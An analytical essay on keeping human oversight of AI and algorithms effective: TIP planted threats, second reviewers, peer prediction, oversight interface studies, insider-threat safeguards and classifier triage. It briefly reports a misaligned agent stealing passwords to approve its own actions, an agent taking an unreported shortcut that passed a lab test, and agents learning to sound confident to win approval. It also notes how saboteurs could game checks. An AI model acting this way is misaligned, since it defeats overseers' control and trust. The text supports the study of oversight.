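People who work around a bad tool may be protecting the public. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*, predictive policing can send officers back to the places they already patrol most, because an algorithm trained on police records may reflect where the police have been more than where crime is highest. An officer who is slow to act on such a system's predictions could spare a neighbourhood some unwarranted attention. In studies that Pruss reviews, child-neglect screeners in Pennsylvania reduced the racial disparity that an algorithm would have produced on its own, and a risk tool in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it.

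Discretion can also do harm. In Kentucky, judges ignored a tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities in pretrial release grew. Virginia's judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. These judges could have done this without thinking of themselves as resisting anything. Defending resistance therefore depends on what the person is trying to prevent and whether they are right about it, not on a general distrust of algorithms.

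A reviewer who overrides a biased score to protect the person it describes has fitting intentions and is doing the job, even if the employer dislikes it. The same defence can cover refusing to sign or slowing down to check, but hardly ever approving things unread, because that lets the bad tool's errors through. It is also hard to extend to the rater who picked the worst answers. Someone may sincerely believe that AI companies are doing harm, but if the sabotage works, it first harms the users who get worse answers.

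Open resistance also has the advantage that others can learn from it. When Pennsylvania's judges told Pruss that their tool was useless, the state could in principle fix it or scrap it. Officers who secretly corrupt a system's data leave managers believing that it works, or that it fails for some technical reason. But employers that ignore or punish open objections have less reason to be surprised by secret resistance. Wells Fargo's staff raised their concerns openly and got a shorter deadline, and the Communications Workers of America complains that restrictive non-disclosure agreements discourage data workers from speaking up.

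## Trials and design studies of remedies

An employer that doubts its reviewers can test them with planted errors, have a second person check their work, improve the job, treat them as a security risk or ask them to review less. How well each remedy works depends on whether the reviewer is bored, resentful or a saboteur. None of the studies below tried a remedy on known saboteurs, so the last column of this table is based on reasoning.

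| Remedy | Bored reviewer | Resentful reviewer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Probably help | Help if pay depends on them, but may add to the resentment | Fail if the saboteur can tell planted errors from real ones |
| Second reviewer | Helps if neither relies on the other | Helps if the second reviewer has no grievance | Can stop bad approvals or bad rejections, but not easily both |
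| Better work | Probably helps | Helps if the work caused the grievance | Little effect |
| Security measures | Little effect | Little effect, apart from a safe way to complain | Make bribery and tampering harder |
| Automatic approval of routine items | Removes the dullest work | Leaves less effort to withhold | Leaves fewer chances, but more important ones |

### Planted errors at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives that almost never appear. To keep them looking, and to measure how well they look, many airports use threat image projection (TIP):

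1. The system picks a small share of passengers' bags, usually between 1% and 4%.
2. It adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of each of these bags.
3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was fictional.
4. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.
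5. The system records whether the screener caught each fictional threat, and the share caught is the screener's score.

EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. The idea predates airport screening; Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

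The best field evidence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, who tested whether screeners' scores on planted threats distinguish good screeners from bad ones. Their paper, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. In the first half-year, a screener had to see 93 planted threats before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year, this had risen to 189. For decisions that affect a person's job, they recommend at least 80% and ideally over 90%. Reaching 90% took 357 planted threats in the first half-year and 728 in the last, which was more than any screener saw in that last half-year.

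The scores became less informative because screeners caught more of the planted threats, which left less room for their scores to differ. Screeners may have become more skilled or begun to recognise the images. Recognition is probably not the whole explanation, because a typical screener who stayed all four years would have seen each threat item only about five times, usually from different angles.

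The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 such tests. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would turn a 79% chance into about 85%. An earlier study found a similar link in one dataset but not in another.

So planted errors can measure how well people catch real ones. Buser and colleagues did not test whether planted errors also help people catch more real ones, because all the screeners worked with TIP, which left no comparison group. The case that they do rests mainly on experiments like Wolfe and colleagues', in which people missed fewer targets when targets were more common.

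The scores also ignored false alarms. The system kept only a total count of the ordinary bags that screeners stopped, and many of these contained oversized liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out. The scores therefore can't show whether a screener scored well by stopping too many bags.

### Recognisable images and unhappy staff

Some planted threats look fake because, for example, a bomb seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or lies at an odd angle to the laptop and belt beside it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners search 600 images with planted threats, mixed with many harmless ones. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. Odd angles, which affected about one image in six, raised the chance of finding a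 threat by about 6.5 percentage points. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate on planted threats would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

The choice of bag distorted the scores more. TIP often puts a threat in a nearly empty tray, where it is easy to see, but a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. An employer that plants errors in short, simple AI outputs would likewise overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

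These results are reassuring about honest screeners, who were looking for threats and were sometimes helped by a poorly made image. They don't show how well a saboteur, who has a reason to try, could tell planted threats from real ones.

Immediate feedback also gives saboteurs an opportunity. If the screen reveals that a flagged error wasn't planted, a saboteur who can still withdraw the flag knows that it is safe to do so. The system should therefore make the decision final before revealing anything. TIP handles this sensibly, since staff inspect the bag if the suspected threat wasn't planted. But Buser and colleagues warn that honest screeners may also misread the feedback as meaning that a bag with no planted threat is safe.

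Supporters of TIP expect regular feedback to motivate screeners, who would otherwise rarely learn whether they were right. The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because monitoring with feedback was associated with more stress and lower job satisfaction. Neither airport study examined whether screeners resented the tests.

How employers respond when reviewers miss planted errors probably matters a great deal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. These should cause less resentment than a fine, and they suit a reviewer who is tired or bored. They do little about a reviewer who misses errors on purpose and may welcome the break. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could later use the results to judge performance, even if they first promised not to.

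### How many planted errors make a fair test

Suppose an employer plants ten errors and passes any reviewer who catches at least six:

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 97% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 14% | 0.1% |

The test easily separates a careful reviewer from one who does about as badly as Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, but it is much worse at judging reviewers in between. With one planted error per 100 items, the test takes 1,000 items, or about a month for a developer who answers 50 prompts each working day. A test with 100 planted errors, roughly what the airport needed for a rough ranking, would take most of a year.

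If the employer repeats the ten-error test every month, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in a year. The chance of failing two given tests in a row is only about 0.1%, so an employer should retest people before accusing them of neglect. Planting errors more often gives faster results, but reviewers then spend more time on fictional problems.

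### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. But each may make less effort because the other is there. If both catch rates fall to 50%, the pair misses 25% of errors, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss at half the cost.

Reviewers' misses are also rarely independent. Two colleagues who have the same training, or who see the same misleading AI explanation, are likely to miss the same errors. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors overall but one error in ten is too subtle for either, the pair misses about 11% of errors, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

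A bored reviewer working with a partner has less reason to relax if neither can see the other's decision and the employer keeps separate records of what each one catches. A partner from another team, with a different manager, is less likely to share a resentful reviewer's grievance, or a bad habit like the sleeping at Peach Bottom.

How well a second reviewer limits a saboteur depends on how the employer settles disagreements. Suppose one reviewer is a saboteur and the other is honest and catches 80% of errors. If either reviewer can stop an output, the honest one stops 80% of errors, but the saboteur can block every good output. If both must object, the saboteur can't block good outputs alone but can let every error through. Calling in a third, honest reviewer to settle disagreements prevents the saboteur from blocking good outputs, but the team catches only 64% of errors, since both honest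 reviewers have to spot each one. The best rule depends on whether missed errors or blocked good outputs do more harm.

### Paying reviewers to agree

Planted errors require the employer to know the right answer. Where nobody knows it in advance, the employer can compare reviewers with each other. Peer prediction pays only for informative agreement, because paying for any agreement would reward two reviewers who approve everything. In a simple version, the employer measures how often two reviewers give the same answer on the same case, then subtracts how often their answers match on different cases. Two reviewers who approve everything match 100% of the time on both measures, so they score zero.

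This version fails when reviewers can copy an AI. Suppose two caseworkers decide which applicants are eligible for a benefit, and half of the applicants are. The AI is right 90% of the time. A careful caseworker corrects 80% of its mistakes and makes no new ones.

| What the two caseworkers do | Agreement on the same case | Agreement on different cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 |
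| Both check carefully | 96.8% | 50% | 46.8 |
| One checks, the other copies the AI | 92% | 50% | 42 |
| Both copy the AI | 100% | 50% | 50 |

Copying the AI takes no effort and pays the most. The AI's answers vary from case to case, so two people who copy them seem to have examined each application. A caseworker who checks honestly while a colleague copies earns less than if both had copied.

The employer can fix this by hiding the AI's answer from one of the two caseworkers. Suppose that caseworker is right 85% of the time and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. The other then scores 33.6 by checking carefully and only 28 by copying. But the caseworker without the AI has to do the whole job by hand, and the gain from checking shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI errs on 1% of cases instead of 10%, checking adds only about 0.6 points instead of 5.6. This is the contracting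 paradox again, as the general result of Yin and colleagues implies.

A well-designed version could motivate a bored reviewer, or a resentful one who still wants the money, if errors are common enough. A lone saboteur also loses some pay, because false answers disagree with honest ones. However, two saboteurs who reverse every answer would agree with each other as often as two honest reviewers do. Pairing reviewers at random and anonymously would make it harder for them to coordinate this.

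### Making oversight less dull

Instead of testing reviewers, an employer can try to make them want to do the job. Cedric Faas and colleagues, who ran the delivery-drone experiment, have also done two studies of what makes oversight pleasant or unpleasant.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues recruited 12 people who had graded students' work in psychology or computer science. Working in groups of three, they had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Each group then discussed the experience and built a paper model of a better interface.

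Most participants at first tried to regrade every answer, which they found slow and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant, who set out to save students from failing because of an AI mistake, had a better time than the others. The participants' designs included ways to sort out unusual answers, information about how confident the AI was, reminders to take breaks and a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers.

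Two groups also removed the button for accepting each grade, so that overseers would step in only where they saw a problem. This could stop a conscientious overseer from regrading everything, and it keeps meaningless approvals out of the log. But it lets a lazy overseer finish without opening any answers.

In the second study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) observed eight tutors at work on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and the tutors had to read and comment on at least five of its conversations each week. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

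At the first workshop, halfway through, the tutors called the work boring and tedious. They could choose their own methods and the workload was manageable, but they didn't know whether their comments had any effect. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Their comments also contradicted each other, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave.

In week nine, the researchers made six changes, including adding a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors, and feedback on the tutors' comments. They also used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions, which they did only once in the study. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. On the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported feeling more competent than before, and the eighth reported no change. The tutors still doubted that their work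 mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for the lack of a visible effect of the tutors' work on the AI or the students.

This is useful evidence about boredom, but it doesn't show that more enjoyable work leads to better review. The study had no comparison group, the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, and nobody measured how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. A filter could even make oversight worse. In the grading workshops, some participants preferred answers that were easy or fun to check. Tutors who filter for conversations like that may enjoy the job more but miss the AI's mistakes in the dull ones.

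Reviewers who are resentful because they feel bored or powerless may welcome these changes, but a sharing page won't make up for low pay. Reviewers who want the AI to fail may also not want their comments to improve it.

### Pay, job security, rotation and the power to stop

None of the studies described so far raised reviewers' basic pay or guaranteed their jobs and then measured their catch rate, so the evidence for either remedy is indirect. Call-centre workers who felt well treated were less likely to exploit weaker checks, which suggests that decent pay might reduce resentment. For people who work mainly for the money, however, a higher wage changes nothing unless they could lose it by doing the job badly.

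Job security addresses the fear of replacement more directly. An employer could promise in writing that, for two years, it won't cut reviewers' jobs because of improvements their corrections made possible. If reviewers believed the promise, they would have much less reason for sabotage. A vague assurance from a manager who is also planning layoffs probably wouldn't convince them.

Rotation is a remedy for tired or bored reviewers. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed positions about every 20 minutes. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, people's performance on tasks with rare targets often falls within half an hour, and one airport study found a drop after ten minutes when the workload was high.

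Rotation can't do much for reviewers who hardly read from the start. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, so frequent breaks would probably not have raised their catch rate much. Rotation can also help against saboteurs, because a colleague who takes over the same work may notice what the first reviewer let through.

Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, recommends that organisations decide in advance who may halt an AI agent, withdraw its access, order it to repeat a task or challenge its results. The Wells Fargo manager whose staff began reading affidavits lacked this kind of authority. The report also recommends that employers set aside time and training for oversight instead of adding it to a full workload.

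The power to stop the system would most help reviewers who have given up because nobody listens to them. It does little for a reviewer who doesn't care, and it gives a saboteur a way to block good work. An employer can limit this abuse by letting any reviewer pause the system but requiring a second person's agreement to keep it off for long.

### Treating reviewers as a security risk

Security specialists plan for insiders who want to do harm. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two other institutions, applies threat modelling to human oversight. The researchers diagram how information passes between the AI, its users, the reviewers and their superiors. They then list what needs protection, go through a standard checklist of attacks and match safeguards to each one. The list of things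 to protect includes the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. One of these is that the reviewer has good intentions, so the paper treats those intentions as something an attacker could damage.

A bribe directly corrupts the reviewer's intentions. A threat undermines the reviewer's self-control, because someone else decides what the reviewer does. A stolen password lets an attacker act in the reviewer's name, and Ditz and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI agent might steal one to approve its own actions. They also describe disgruntled employees as an insider threat that deserves special attention in human oversight.

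Their safeguards include:

- training reviewers to recognise manipulation, bribery and pressure;
- secure channels for reporting wrongdoing, and clear steps for reporting threats;
- rules on conflicts of interest, with a duty to disclose them;
- software that detects break-ins, and encryption of data;
- "red teams" that pose as attackers to find weaknesses.

These measures make the most sense for an honest reviewer whom an outsider tries to corrupt. A reviewer who already wants to do harm can complete the training and disclose nothing on the form. Software that detects break-ins may miss a saboteur who logs in normally and clicks "approve". Ditz and colleagues offer the measures as a minimum and did not test how well they work.

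Two points in their analysis are more useful against saboteurs. First, reviewers should have no way to edit or delete their own records, because one who is bribed or threatened could otherwise hide what happened. Second, red teams could test reviewers as well as attack the computers, by offering them a fake bribe or slipping a disguised error into the work they review, though employees who later learn of this may trust their employer less.

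A secure reporting channel could also help with resentment if it accepts complaints about impossible workloads as well as about threats. With one, Wells Fargo's staff could have reached someone outside their chain of command.

### Giving routine approvals to a classifier

The employer can also have an automated classifier, rather than people, approve routine items. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and boredom and resentment don't affect it. People could then concentrate on plans and on cases that are difficult for the classifier.

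Suppose a coding agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. Reviewers who perform like Anthropic's testers would stop about 14 of the dangerous commands, and the classifier would stop 89. Suppose the classifier also refers its 200 least certain decisions to a person, and these include half of the 11 dangerous commands it would have missed. A reviewer who catches 80% of the missed commands in that group would raise the total stopped to about 93. That reviewer reads 200 commands instead of 10,000, and careful reading finds a dangerous command more often because nearly 3% of them are dangerous instead of 1%.

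The benefit depends on whether the classifier's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. If it classifies all 11 missed commands as safe with high confidence, none of them will go to the reviewer. The commands may look safe to people too, as Anthropic's results suggest. Agarwal and colleagues also predicted that sending people only the uncertain cases would barely improve on the AI alone.

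Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on AI get less practice at the work and become worse at judging it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which companies train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and the agents learn to sound confident instead of being careful.

The first argument is plausible, but much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to write, learn or solve problems rather than check its work. One study the paper cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence on whether a developer who reviews commands for a year gets worse at reviewing them. The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment.

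The argument also doesn't clearly count against a classifier. Clicking through thousands of safe prompts is poor practice for recognising a dangerous one, so developers may lose little skill by giving it up. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks, limits within which an agent may act without approval, and batch reviews of related changes. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and write down their own view before seeing the AI's. A developer who no longer answers 50 prompts a day, at ten seconds each, saves about 40 minutes a week that they could spend on such exercises.

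The fieldwork that Passi and Singh report raises a harder problem for the idea of reserving human review for plans. (Passi is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.) At a computational biology laboratory, researchers asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent them all, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. By chance, the answer was close enough to pass the laboratory's test. A reviewer who approved a sensible plan and then checked the final number would have missed the shortcut, because the agent took it between those two steps.

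Checking everything in between is rarely practical. In another example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh want developers to show reviewers a few well-chosen signs of trouble instead. The laboratory's lead researcher used a simple graph of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move alternately when it walks, so any other pattern means something has gone wrong. But the graph would still look plausible if an agent attached every label one video frame late.

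With less to read, a willing reviewer could examine such evidence properly, and a bored one would at least have more interesting cases. But each remaining decision would matter more, and a saboteur who was the only specialist handling difficult cases could affect all of them. An employer that reduces human review should have someone else recheck a random sample of the specialist's decisions and some of the commands that the classifier approved without human review.
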